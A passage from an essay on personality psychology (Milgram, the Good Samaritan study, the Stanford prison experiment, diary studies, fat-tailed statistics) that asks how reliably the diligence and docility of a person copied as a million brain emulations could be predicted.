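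Mischel gives the example of people who are especially sensitive to rejection. They are already on the lookout for signs of it, so if a partner pays attention to somebody else at a party, they interpret this as rejection. They brood, get angry, and may try to control the partner. Overall, they may be no angrier than anyone else, and they can be exceptionally caring when nothing suggests rejection. Their average behavior over a month would not reveal this pattern if the partner was attentive the whole time.

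Unlike averages, the theory gives the firm a reason to expect behaviour to carry over to places the person has never been, because it ties behaviour to the psychological features of a situation. If Ruth becomes defensive whenever someone she respects criticises her work, the theory predicts that a copy of her will do the same in a virtual office, provided that the copy respects the critic and takes the remark as criticism. The network can also be set off from within, by a mood or something the person imagines.

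Such predictions, however, require knowing the person's network. Mischel describes the model as a "meta-theory", a framework for asking how a particular person's units interact. By itself, it predicts that Ruth has a profile but not what that profile is. Almost any pattern of behaviour would fit some network, so the camp results are stronger evidence that stable patterns exist than for this account of what causes them.

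### Traits and situations in 61 countries

Most of this evidence comes from North America. In *Cultural Differences in the Personality Triad*, Kuper, Gardiner and colleagues used data from the International Situations Project to test whether the same relations hold elsewhere. The 15,221 participants, mostly students, came from 61 countries and one other region. Each described one situation from the previous day, rated it on seven characteristics (such as whether it involved a duty or a threat), and reported how they had behaved. They also filled in questionnaires on the Big Five and on a sixth trait, honesty-humility.

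Traits and situations both had sizeable links with behaviour, and these links were broadly similar around the world. Some cultural differences appeared, but not the ones that theory suggested. For instance, situations had weaker effects in collectivist cultures, where people might be expected to adjust more to circumstances. Traits were also linked to the kinds of situation people were in, but less strongly.

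The interactions between traits and situations were small, and fewer of them reached statistical significance. Kuper and colleagues tested whether people who score high on a trait respond differently from others to a feature of situations, for example whether conscientious people in general react more strongly to duties. In the camp study, Shoda and colleagues tested whether each child had a pattern of their own. The two findings can both be true if people's patterns are stable but have little to do with their trait scores. In that case, the firm could give Ruth a Big Five questionnaire in twenty minutes, but it would have to watch her to learn how her carefulness varies with the situation.

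Because the project recorded only one situation per person, it cannot show whether anybody was consistent. All the data are self-reported, and the three kinds of behaviour covered (taking charge, being enthusiastic and being negative about oneself) are fairly different from diligence or docility. The agreement between countries is encouraging about traits in general, since life in Senegal and life in Norway differ in many ways. But the participants were mostly describing life in a society they knew, so the project did not test whether people keep their traits when they are suddenly moved to an unfamiliar one.

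### Situations outside the sample

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that both sets of acts come from the same pool of situations. Suppose instead that acts in an office correlate .20 with one another, as do acts in the life of a copy, but an office act correlates only .05 with an act in the copy's life. Averages of 25 office acts would still correlate .86 with other such averages, but only .22 with averages of 25 acts from the copy's life (.05 / .232). Even with an unlimited number of acts on each side, this second correlation would rise no higher than .25. The firm would have a reliable measure of behavior in the office, but that measure would predict the copy's behavior poorly. The firm couldn't discover this from its office data, because estimating the .05 requires observing acts in the copy's life as well.

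The .05 is invented, and the true figure might be much higher. Diener and Larsen's averages did carry over between quite different parts of people's lives, but these were all parts of lives the people were already living.

If-then profiles have a similar gap, because they cover only situations that have already come up. Even a common situation may provide too little data if the behaviour is rare. At the camp, adults praised children all summer, but only one child responded to praise with physical aggression, so Shoda and colleagues could not calculate how stable the profiles for physical aggression were over the five situations.

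The firm's best hope is that a copy would face familiar situations. Copies would presumably still have dull tasks, irritating colleagues, and supervisors who praise and criticise them, and Ruth has a history with all of these. But she has never met a thousand versions of herself, or learned at lunchtime that her owner means to delete her by evening. Her reaction to that news would depend on whether she saw deletion as a kind of death or as no worse than forgetting an afternoon. The researchers at the camp learned which features of a situation mattered by asking the children and staff who lived there. Researchers can't yet do this for emulations, because nobody has lived as one.

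## Experiments that change the situation

People partly choose the places they go, so watching them in different places doesn't show how much the place itself changes their behaviour. Experimenters can solve this by assigning people to situations at random. The groups should then have similar mixes of personalities, so if they behave differently, the situation is the likely cause. The most famous experiments of this kind tested whether people would obey harmful orders or help strangers, and many people have concluded from them that circumstances overpower character.

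### Milgram's obedience experiments

In 1961 the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited people around New Haven, Connecticut, for what they believed was a study of memory at Yale University. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes 40 men, including postal clerks, teachers, salesmen and labourers. Each man drew lots with a likeable accountant, who was secretly working for Milgram, to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips were marked "Teacher", so the accountant was always the learner.

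The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and sat the teacher at a machine with 30 switches, running from 15 to 450 volts. The teacher had to test the learner on pairs of words and give a shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The learner received no shocks, but the teacher had felt a real one of 45 volts and had good reason to think the machine worked. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The learner pounded again at 315 volts, then went silent. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher balked, the experimenter had four set replies, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." A teacher who still refused after the fourth was free to stop.

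Of the 40 men, 26 went all the way to 450 volts, and none stopped before 300. Fourteen psychology students who read a description of the procedure had predicted that about 1 percent would go to the end. The men had already been told they could keep the $4.50 fee whatever happened, so they had little to lose by refusing. Many were distressed. They sweated, trembled and dug their fingernails into their skin, and three had uncontrollable fits of laughter.

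Milgram thought that these men did have lasting dispositions, and that two deeply ingrained ones were in conflict, one not to hurt people and the other to obey legitimate authority. On his account, the situation determined which of the two prevailed.

### How far obedience moved

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, with 780 people in all. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the results and confirmed the figures against his original data sheets. In the 21 versions where going to 450 volts meant obeying the experimenter, 43.6 percent of people went that far, but the rate varied widely between versions.

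| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person works the switches while the participant reads out the words | 37 of 40 |
| Two other teachers press the participant to obey | 29 of 40 |
| Learner only pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 |
| Learner mentions heart trouble at the start | 26 of 40 |
| The same, with different actors | 20 of 40 |
| Learner cries out from the next room (the standard version) | 25 of 40 |
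| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and gives a phone number | 9 of 40 |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Participant chooses the level of each shock | 1 of 40 |

When Milgram let participants choose the shock level themselves, almost none gave the maximum, so a wish to hurt people can't explain the other results. Haslam and colleagues found that explicit orders to raise the voltage had the strongest effect of anything Milgram varied. Obedience was highest when somebody else worked the switches. An employer of emulations could likewise divide a harmful job among many copies so that few of them did the part that caused the harm.

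Small differences in obedience between versions mean little. Changing only the actors lowered the number who obeyed from 26 to 20. Milgram also ran a version in a shabby office in Bridgeport, where 19 of 40 obeyed. Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect of the setting once they accounted for the other differences between versions, although textbooks often cite the Bridgeport result as evidence that Yale's prestige had raised obedience.

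### Replications and archival criticism

Ethics committees would no longer allow Milgram's full procedure, so recent researchers usually stop at 150 volts, as Jerry Burger did in 2009. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that 36 of 40 Polish participants went that far, compared with 31 of another 40 who had first spent time teaching the learner the material. The difference could be due to chance, although the second group needed more prodding. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers refused to obey in laboratory work with real shocks. Researchers have therefore found high obedience in laboratories other than Milgram's and decades after 1961.

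A French team went beyond 150 volts by staging the experiment as a television game show, with a TV weather forecaster as the host and authority figure. Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (2015) report in *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* that 81 percent of the 32 people in the standard version went to the maximum of 460 volts. When the host left the stage, the rate was 28 percent, but that was two of only seven people.

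Historians who have examined Milgram's archive trust his account less than they used to. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went well beyond the four set replies. According to Lönnqvist's *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), Milgram adjusted the procedure in advance until it produced high compliance, and edited his teaching film to play down resistance. Milgram also reported that nearly all participants believed the shocks were real, but many doubted it. If so, the 65 percent figure overstates how many would knowingly have tortured a stranger. The comparison between versions of the experiment is more reliable, since doubters probably took part in all of them, but Milgram's notes suggest that some versions were harder to believe than others.

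Psychologists also disagree about why people obeyed. Milgram later proposed that they had entered an "agentic state", in which they saw themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and felt little responsibility. Others think that participants identified with science and wanted to help it. Young (2024), in *Participants go further for ‘hard’ science studies*, describes research in which people were readier to follow harmful instructions from a team that seemed to be doing "hard" science. In an experiment by Bègue and Vezirian, people who had just written about the good aspects of science went further in poisoning what they took to be a live fish. (It was a robot.)

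A third explanation is that people dreaded a face-to-face confrontation with the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski favour the agentic state explanation, but they cite an analysis of the different versions of Milgram's experiment that supports this third one. On average, 55 percent of participants continued to the final shock in versions where stopping meant clashing with the experimenter, compared with 11 percent in versions where it did not.

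Why a person obeys matters to a firm that wants docile copies. Ruth, the accounts clerk, would look equally docile in the office whether she obeys because she hates confrontation or because she believes in the firm's work. If she hates confrontation, a copy of her may stop obeying when no manager is in the room. If she believes in the work, the copy may carry on alone for years, then stop if it learns something that destroys that belief.

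### Seminary students in a hurry

In December 1970, Darley and Batson tested whether a minor circumstance could stop people from helping a stranger (*From Jerusalem to Jericho*, 1973). They asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk and walk to the next building to record it. Some were to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help a robbery victim after two religious men have passed him by. The rest were to speak about jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students they were late, some that they were expected now, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

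| Condition | Offered help |
|---|---|
| A few minutes to spare | 63% |
| Expected now | 45% |
| Already late | 10% |

Several students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man. Three measures of the students' religiosity did not predict who helped.

The experiment had only 40 students, so these percentages represent 5 of 8, 10 of 22 and 1 of 10. The effect of hurry was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain. The experiment was also too small to show that nothing else mattered. Of the students who were to speak on the parable, 53 percent helped, against 29 percent of the others, which would be a large effect if it were real. A true correlation of almost .30 between a trait and helping, about as strong as critics of traits thought such correlations ever got, could also easily go undetected in a group this size. Darley and Batson measured why the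 students were religious, not how kind they were.

Personality did show in how students helped. Some helpers refused to leave even after the man assured them he was all right, and insisted on taking him for coffee or telling him about Christ. These students tended to have the most orthodox beliefs. Darley and Batson suggested that people decide instantly whether to stop, so the situation is likely to control that decision, while deciding how to help takes more thought and leaves more room for personality.

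Darley and Batson also doubted that the hurried students were callous. Some students realized only afterwards that the man might need help. Others arrived visibly upset because they had been torn between helping him and being on time for the experimenter, who was relying on them. Those students were being dependable, which is part of what employers mean by conscientious. For the same reason, a copy with a permanent backlog of work might often fail to stop and help.

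### Two mock prisons

In 1971 Philip Zimbardo turned the basement of Stanford's psychology department into a mock prison and randomly assigned 24 young men to be guards or prisoners. According to the University of Melbourne's *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*, guards were tormenting prisoners by the second day, and Zimbardo ended the planned two-week experiment on the sixth. He concluded that the guards' aggression was a natural result of wearing the uniform. If that were right, a firm that put copies of Ruth in charge of other copies would have good reason to worry that they would mistreat them, however gentle Ruth was.

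The French researcher Thibault Le Texier later went through the experiment's archive and titled his book about the experiment *Histoire d'un mensonge* ("Story of a Lie"). In-Mind's *Doing ill for ‘the greater good’* highlights an 18-minute recording in which the prison's "warden", who worked for Zimbardo, meets a guard who was reluctant to play the part. Other records show that the experimenters coached the guards to make prisoners feel bored, afraid and powerless, including through blindfolds and strip searches. Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment* concludes from the tapes that giving people the role of guard did not by itself make them cruel.

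Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher ran another mock prison with the BBC, this time without coaching the guards. According to Lönnqvist, coercion did not take hold and the participants organised themselves more equally. This contradicts the claim that a guard's uniform is enough to produce cruelty. The study does not prove that people left to themselves are kind, because the more equal arrangement had begun to break down by the end, with some participants wanting a harsher regime.

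Each study had only one prison, and in a single group a few forceful people can change the outcome. The guards were coached in one study but not in the other, and the two results fit Milgram's fairly well, since people were much more likely to do harm when someone in authority wanted them to. Experiments that give people power without such coaching are better evidence about what power does.

### Situational effects as correlations

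Critics of traits had argued that if personality correlates no more than .30 or .40 with behaviour, situations must account for most of the rest. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer checked this by converting the results of famous situational experiments into correlations.

The conversion is simple when an experiment has two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no outcome:

*r* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / (2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))

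Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of each group that obeyed, and *p* is the share of everyone who did. In Milgram's standard version, 62.5 percent obeyed, compared with 22.5 percent when the experimenter left. The overall share is 42.5 percent, so the correlation between the experimenter's presence and obedience is .40 / (2 × √(.425 × .575)), or about .40. Most people find this effect dramatic, but it is about the same size as the correlations that critics had dismissed as too small to matter.

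Funder gives the 1983 results in his W. W. Norton textbook. Ignoring signs, the effect on helping was .39 for hurry and .38 for the number of bystanders, and two effects on obedience in Milgram's experiments were .42 and .36. These classic findings were chosen because they were striking. A later review of social psychology found an average situational effect of only .21.

This removed the main reason for thinking that situations matter more than traits. Low correlations between traits and behavior were never evidence that situations have strong effects, because the variation that trait scores leave unexplained also comes from chance, poor measurement and each person's own way of reacting to circumstances.

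The size of a situational effect depends on which situations are compared, so this doesn't show that traits and situations are equally powerful. The same formula gives .72 when we compare the version in which participants chose the shocks (1 of 40) with the one in which other teachers urged them on (29 of 40). An average over ordinary experiments is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a very large change in circumstances, such as moving from an accounts office to life as one of a million copies.

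### Which people obey

Of Milgram's first 40 participants, 26 obeyed and 14 refused to go on. All of them faced the same situation, so something about the individuals must have mattered too. Milgram was sure that obedience had a basis in personality but admitted he had not found it.

Bègue and colleagues looked for a link between personality and obedience among the contestants of the French game show. Eight months after the show, they phoned the contestants, presenting the call as an opinion poll, and 66 people answered a short Big Five questionnaire. More agreeable people had given stronger shocks (a correlation of .26), and so had more conscientious people (.34). The other three traits made no detectable difference. People who placed themselves further to the political left tended to stop earlier.

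The sample was small, so the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, running from .03 to .47 for agreeableness and from .11 to .54 for conscientiousness. Because people answered the questionnaire after the experiment, having obeyed or refused may have changed how they saw themselves, although eight months is a long time for that effect to last. Other results are mixed. In an American experiment with 39 students, the more conscientious ones were more reluctant to obey. *Instrumental harm toward animals in a milgram-like experiment in France* reports that people low in empathy went further in a later version of the robot-fish experiment, so the sympathetic side of agreeableness may make people less likely to obey.

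Still, the French result is a problem for anyone who wants to copy a diligent and docile person, because roughly those traits went with giving stronger shocks. Lasting docility can be dangerous, though most discussion of emulations treats its loss as the danger. Suppose Ruth's copies stay as obliging as she was, and a new manager tells them to falsify the accounts, or a thief steals the file and gives them orders. If they obey, perhaps a million copies at a time will do harm without any change in disposition. Whether a docile workforce is safe depends on who is in charge of it, which no test of Ruth's personality can determine.

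### The philosophers' argument against broad traits

Around 2000 the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used these experiments to argue that most people do not have virtues or vices as we usually understand them. They were arguing against the idea that most people have what Doris calls global traits. Someone with compassion as a global trait shows it reliably when the same kind of situation recurs, and also across very different situations, including those that make compassion difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the argument that goes roughly like this.

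1. If most people had virtues and vices as global traits, suitable experiments would find most people behaving accordingly.
2. Suitable experiments do not find this.
3. Therefore most people do not have virtues and vices as global traits.
4. Ethical theories in the tradition of Aristotle assume that people do have such traits.
5. Therefore those theories are in trouble.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Harman and Doris relied more on how little it took to change people's behaviour than on how badly people behaved. In one of their examples, people heard what sounded like a bookcase falling on a woman in the next room. Of those who were alone, 70 percent went to help, compared with 7 percent of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. Harman and Doris argued that a compassionate person would not be so easily put off. They did not claim that nobody has ever been compassionate,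 and Doris allowed that a few people may be. He also accepted that people have the narrow "local" traits already mentioned.

Gopal Sreenivasan questioned in 2002 whether the experiments were fair tests of virtue. He argued that the situation must clearly call for the virtue and the participant must see it that way. By that standard, the seminary experiment is a poor test of compassion, because some of the hurried students didn't realise that the man might be in trouble, and others had made a promise to somebody else. Milgram's experiment is harder to dismiss, because a man pounding on a wall after a 300-volt shock is a fairly clear case, at least for participants who believed the shocks were real.

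Rachana Kamtekar objected to the definition of a trait. In the Aristotelian tradition, a virtue is a disposition to judge, feel and act appropriately, and it requires practical wisdom about what matters in life as a whole. On this view, a person's behaviour should be consistent with their own goals and values, but it may look erratic to an observer who doesn't know what those are. This is a more realistic picture of character than a fixed tendency to help, but it is harder to test, since almost any behaviour could be consistent with some set of goals. Many of Milgram's participants still acted inconsistently by their own standards, since they said that what they were doing was wrong.

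Many defenders of virtue ethics accept, as Aristotle did, that virtue is rare. That rarity need not stop the firm, which needs only one mind to copy. But a person with practical wisdom would think about each order before following it and refuse the bad ones, so an employer looking for docility would probably not hire that person.

### One session per person

Nearly all these experiments placed each participant in one situation, once. They can therefore show that changing the situation changes how many people obey or help, but not whether the same people are always the most obedient or helpful. Suppose each person obeys once the pressure passes a certain level, fixed for that person, and people feel more pressure when the experimenter is in the room. Then the nine people who obeyed after the experimenter left would also have obeyed if he had stayed, and ranking people by obedience would give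 the same order in both situations. Milgram's figures are consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with some people obeying only when watched and others only when unwatched. He would have had to test the same people in both situations to distinguish between the two explanations.

The experiments were also short. Milgram thought part of the strain came from how fast the conflict arose, because the learner began to protest within minutes and the teacher had little time to reflect. The seminary students had only a few seconds to decide whether to help. Even the Stanford prison experiment lasted only six days. Over a month, the guards who went along with the coaching might have tired of it or behaved worse.

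One of Milgram's observers described a confident businessman who was stuttering and twisting his hands within 20 minutes. He muttered "Oh God, let's stop it", but went on obeying to the end. If he had been told to do the same thing every day for weeks, he might have refused, broken down, or got used to it. An owner of emulations would need to know which, because copies would be under orders for far longer than 20 minutes.

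## Diary studies and the rare acts of a mind copied a million times

Milgram saw each participant once, on a very unusual day. In diary studies, people report how they are acting many times over the course of ordinary days. Fleeson used this method, which psychologists call experience sampling. Participants answer as soon as their device prompts them, so they have little time to forget what they did or revise the memory.

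People in diary studies still report on themselves, and they miss a lot of prompts. In *How Stable, Really?*, Gori, Dewey and colleagues (2022) followed two American students for about a week with a device that prompted them roughly twice an hour, twelve hours a day. One answered about 75 times and the other 102. Software faults caused some of the gaps, but the students could also silence the device when they were busy. People probably skip more prompts when they are rushed or upset, and an employer would especially want to know how they behave then.

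### How widely one person's states spread

In his 2001 diary studies, Fleeson found that people's behaviour varied about as much from one occasion to the next as their moods did. In 2009 he and Patrick Gallagher pooled fifteen such studies. According to Gori and colleagues, behaviour in the pooled studies again varied more within people than between them, and the typical person regularly showed most levels of most states. Extraverted and conscientious behaviour varied especially widely, which is a problem for a firm that wants diligence. People who were calmer on average also varied less in how calm they were.

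Each person's average is very stable from week to week, correlating at about .9, as already mentioned. Fleeson also found that people differ reliably in how much they vary around their average. Both the average and the spread are harder to measure reliably over a year. Shryock, Condon and Weston used diaries of emotions to find how many reports per person are needed for a measurement to correlate .50 with the same measurement a year later. The average took about 14 reports and the spread about 42. A firm interested in rare lapses needs the spread, so it would need about three times as many reports on Ruth, the accounts clerk, as it would to learn her average.

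The largest recent diary study is by Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*. They texted 1,596 German-speaking adults aged 18 to 40 five times a day, in up to five rounds about five months apart, and analysed 72,211 reports. Differences between people accounted for 48 to 58 percent of the variance in states, depending on the trait. The rest was variation within people, which was less than earlier studies found. The wording may partly explain this, because participants rated how well words such as "shy" and "sociable" described them and may have answered partly from their general idea of themselves. Agreeableness varied least, which is a mildly encouraging sign that docility is stable.

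Even on these figures, one person's states vary about as much as different people's averages do. Suppose Ruth is more careful than about 98 percent of people, so her average is two standard deviations above the population's. If her own states have the same standard deviation and follow a bell curve, she will be less careful than the average person usually is for about one hour in 44. With a million copies of her at work, nearly 23,000 would be below that level at any moment.

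Bauditz and colleagues also asked participants what they were doing and how much the situation seemed to involve a duty. When people felt more duty than usual, they were more conscientious during work but less conscientious during relaxation, perhaps because someone who relaxes while aware of unfinished work is often putting it off. A firm that averaged over Ruth's whole day could miss both effects.

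### Whole Trait Theory

Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme built these findings into Whole Trait Theory, which they set out in 2015. The theory divides a trait into a descriptive part and an explanatory part. The descriptive part is the distribution of a person's states, such as how often Ruth is very careful, fairly careful or careless. The explanatory part is whatever produces those states, which the theory says are goals, beliefs, and ways of interpreting a situation. Ruth may be careful on Monday because the auditors are coming and she wants to impress them, and careless on Friday because nobody will read the report. On this view, people often act conscientiously as a means to an end, and they do so more when it is useful to them.

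The theory draws heavily on Mischel and Shoda's network of beliefs, feelings and goals, but it keeps broad traits, which they found of little use. Two people with quite different goals can both have distributions centred on "careful", which is enough to make them both conscientious.

The division matters to an employer of emulations because a scan could copy only the explanatory part. The copy would start with Ruth's goals, beliefs and habits of interpretation. But her distribution of states also depended on fifteen years of auditors, deadlines and Friday reports, so the copy's distribution would depend on its own circumstances. If Ruth was careful in order to keep her job, and the copy can't lose its job, the same mind could be much less careful on average.

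Critics complain that the theory barely specifies how its explanatory part works. Goals and interpretations are much harder to measure than behaviour, and if researchers can always find some goal that fits what a person did, no result could count against the theory. Daniel Cervone objects more generally to broad traits. He argues that the causes of behaviour are structures inside one person, whereas the Big Five describe how people in a population differ. Ruth may have nothing in her head that corresponds to "conscientiousness", even if the word correctly describes where she ranks. Supporters of the theory answer that structures inside a person can be connected to differences across a population. They point to computer models by Stephen Read and colleagues in which a few motivational systems, for seeking rewards and avoiding threats, generate patterns like the Big Five.

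In *Trait agreeableness moderates the relationship between induced state agreeableness and feeling states*, Leikas (2025) had 74 people keep an ordinary diary, then prompted them to act agreeably for four days and conscientiously for another four. The more agreeable people were by trait, the better and less stressed they felt after acting agreeably. Conscientious people did not seem to benefit more than others from acting conscientiously. If the result holds up, a mind chosen for its agreeableness would have its own reason to stay agreeable, while a mind chosen for its diligence might depend more on outside reasons. But Leikas measured feelings over a few days, and a copy would have to keep acting this way for years.

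### Eight million hours a day

A diary study records a few dozen moments of each person's life. A workforce of copies would live through so many moments that states too rare to appear in a diary would occur every day.

Suppose a million copies of Ruth each work eight hours a day, and each copy's carefulness in each hour is an independent draw from the same normal distribution (a bell curve). That makes eight million draws a day. If trouble comes when carefulness falls at least *k* standard deviations below Ruth's average, the expected number of troubled hours per day is eight million times the probability of a draw that low.

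*How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) gives the odds for a normal curve. A fall of four standard deviations happens once in about 31,560 draws, five once in about 3.5 million, and six once in about a billion. Together, the million copies would therefore have about 250 troubled hours a day if *k* is 4, about two a day if *k* is 5, and one every four months if *k* is 6.

Ruth's fifteen years in the office come to perhaps 26,000 working hours. At a rate of one hour in 31,560, she has probably had one four-standard-deviation lapse or none, and her manager may well have missed it if it happened. Her copies would have 250 on their first day, even if copying were perfect and their lives were exactly like hers.

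The "day" here is a day as the copies experience it. At the thousandfold speed that Hanson considers typical, the copies would live through a thousand such days in one calendar day. The firm would then see about 250,000 four-standard-deviation lapses each calendar day, and a six-standard-deviation lapse about every three hours.

The results depend heavily on *k*, and nobody knows what *k* is for any real kind of trouble. Raising *k* from 5 to 6 makes trouble almost 300 times rarer. A small error in measuring Ruth can matter as much. If the firm underestimates her standard deviation by a sixth, a lapse it believes is six standard deviations away is really five away, and it will happen twice a day instead of three times a year. An error of that size would not be surprising, because the typical error in a standard deviation is around a tenth with 45 reports, about what each participant gave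 Bauditz and colleagues.

### A curve with fatter tails

The normal curve is also an assumption. Many quantities follow a curve that looks similar in the middle but has fatter tails, so extreme values are more common. Student's *t* is a family of such curves, with a setting called degrees of freedom that controls how fat the tails are. The table compares the normal curve with the Student's *t* curve that has five degrees of freedom and the same variance.

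| Fall below Ruth's average | Troubled hours a day, normal curve | Troubled hours a day, Student's *t* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 182,000 | 197,000 |
| 3 | 10,800 | 46,900 |
| 4 | 250 | 14,300 |
| 5 | 2 | 5,300 |
| 6 | 0.008 (one in four months) | 2,300 |

At two standard deviations, the choice of curve hardly matters. At six, it changes the answer by a factor of nearly 300,000.

Ruth could plausibly have the fatter tails. Student's *t* curve results when each draw comes from a normal curve whose spread varies in a certain way. If Ruth has calm weeks and turbulent weeks, her carefulness could follow a normal curve within each week and still have fat tails over the year.

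Ruth's diary could not show which curve is right. For 45 reports, the normal curve and Student's *t* both predict about one that is at least two standard deviations below her average, and almost certainly none that is at least four below. The rating scale also limits how low her reports can go. If she averages 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest rating she can give is 4.5 standard deviations below her average, so her diary cannot record a drop of six standard deviations.

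Pooling many people's diaries would provide more reports, but people differ in how much they vary, and mixing them together produces fat tails even if every individual follows a normal curve. There isn't enough data in any case. *What Predicts Within-Person Variance in Applied Psychology Constructs?* drew on 222 studies with 1,051,808 observations between them, and a million copies would live through that many hours in 63 minutes. Even if all those observations had come from Ruth and none had shown a lapse, a rate of more than 20 lapses a day among her copies would still be consistent with them. (With no events in *n* independent trials, statisticians can usually rule out only rates above about 3/*n*.)

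The diary of the student who answered 75 times contains one small hint of fat tails. Gori and colleagues found that his ratings ranged from 3.5 of his own standard deviations below his average to 3.9 above. Under a normal curve, about one rating in 21,000 would be as high as 3.9. He answered 30 questions each time, or around 2,250 in total, so a rating that extreme is unlikely but not very surprising.

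Banks have relied on the normal curve this far from the average and lost a great deal of money. In August 2007, according to Dowd and colleagues, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs blamed a fund's losses on "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". On a normal curve, even a single move of eight standard deviations would be expected less than once in the age of the universe. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) gives a more recent example, using 2,013 daily returns on the Dow Jones index. A normal curve fitted to these returns puts the chance of losing more than 10 percent in a day at about 1.5 in 10¹⁷, or once in some 270 trillion years of trading, yet the data include such a loss.

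When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, at least two of its partners defended themselves by calling the loss a "10 sigma" event (ten standard deviations from the mean). In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), the former trader Nassim Taleb replies that anyone who gave even a tiny probability to a fat-tailed curve beforehand should conclude from the loss that the normal curve was wrong.

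The same reasoning would apply to the firm. Suppose it starts out 99 percent sure of the normal curve and gives the Student's *t* 1 percent, and on the first day a copy has a six-standard-deviation lapse. The chance of at least one such lapse that day is about 0.8 percent under the normal curve and close to 100 percent under the Student's *t*. By Bayes' rule, the firm should now think the Student's *t* slightly more likely than not. But it would learn this only after the copies were already at work.

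Carefulness may not behave like share prices, because in a market panic one person's selling makes others sell, and nothing quite like that happens inside one clerk. There may also be a limit to how careless anyone can be. If Ruth's carefulness cannot fall more than five standard deviations below her average, then a fall of six never happens, and even the normal curve overestimates how often it does. Estimates from the model for the same person and the same diary can therefore range from none to thousands a day. The model is good evidence that a million copies will do things Ruth was never seen to do, but it is nearly useless for predicting how often they will do things beyond about three standard deviations.

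### Copies that fail together

The model also assumed that the copies' states are independent, which is hard to believe of a million people who begin with the same mind. They might all read the same announcement, use the same faulty accounting program, or reach a dull part of the month together.

Let *s* be the standard deviation of one copy's states, and *r* the correlation between the states of any two copies in the same hour. Each copy's state then has a shared part, which is the same for everybody and has variance *rs*², and a private part with variance (1 − *r*)*s*². Averaging over *N* copies leaves the shared part as it was and divides the variance of the private part by *N*. The variance of the workforce's average is therefore

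*s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*]

With a million independent copies, *r* is 0 and the average has a standard deviation of 0.001*s*, so the firm could rely on the workforce as a whole to be almost perfectly steady, even if individual copies were moody. If *r* is .1, a weak correlation by the standards of personality research, the standard deviation is about 0.32*s*, over three hundred times as large, and adding more copies barely reduces it. Even an *r* of .0001 would make the standard deviation ten times as large as it would be if the copies were independent.

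Correlation bunches the troubled hours together but doesn't change their average number. The next table counts the copies in trouble during one hour, where trouble begins at four standard deviations. An hour counts as bad if the shared part is at least three of its own standard deviations below normal, which happens on average once in 741 hours.

| Correlation between copies | In trouble in a typical hour | In trouble in a bad hour |
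|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 32 | about 32 |
| .1 | about 12 | 650 or more |
| .5 | usually none | 3,900 or more |

With a correlation of 1, all million copies would fail in the same hour, on average once every eleven years or so, with no failures in between. A firm whose copies had worked faultlessly for ten years might think it had chosen a reliable mind to copy, even though the long-run average would still be 250 failures a day.

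Human groups show shared movements of this kind, though the correlations are probably far below 1. In *Personality stability and change across the academic semester*, students rated their personality over the past week, once early in a semester and again about six weeks later. Their average conscientiousness fell from 3.52 to 3.28 on a five-point scale. The students had different courses and lives, so the average presumably fell because they were all further into the semester. If all of Ruth's copies became less careful by half a standard deviation, the number falling to the old four-standard-deviation mark would rise from 250 a day to about 1,900, assuming a normal curve.

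People who think alike can also fail together without any shared mood. Taleb reports that at least sixty people with doctorates in finance lost their money at around the same time as Long-Term Capital Management, on similar trades and with identical methods of managing risk. Each may have looked like a separate, careful investor. Copies of one mind would be far more alike than those investors were. If a badly worded instruction leads Ruth to pay an invoice twice, it will probably lead most of her copies to do the same, even if none of them is in an unusual state.

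The correlation would depend partly on how long the copies have led separate lives, since different experiences would gradually make them less alike. An owner who kept restarting them from the same saved state would keep them similar and preserve any weaknesses they share.

Lapses can also cluster within one copy's life. A bad mood at ten o'clock usually makes a bad mood at eleven more likely, so hourly draws are not independent. Gori and colleagues point out that a standard deviation ignores the order in which states occur. Two clerks can have the same standard deviation even if one has careless hours scattered over the month and the other has a single careless week. A supervisor who checks occasionally would have a good chance of noticing the careless week, but that week could also do more damage, because each mistake might build on the one before.

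### From a careless state to a harmful act

So far the model has counted only states, not the acts a copy commits in them. A copy can have its most careless hour when it has nothing important to do, and it can do harm in an ordinary state. In Milgram's laboratory, people conscientiously followed instructions to give what they thought were dangerous shocks. Refusing an order may even take unusual care and attention, so a count of careless hours could miss disobedience entirely. To predict acts from states, the firm would need to know how likely each act is in each state and how often the chance to commit it comes up. Diary studies of clerks measure neither for rare and serious acts.

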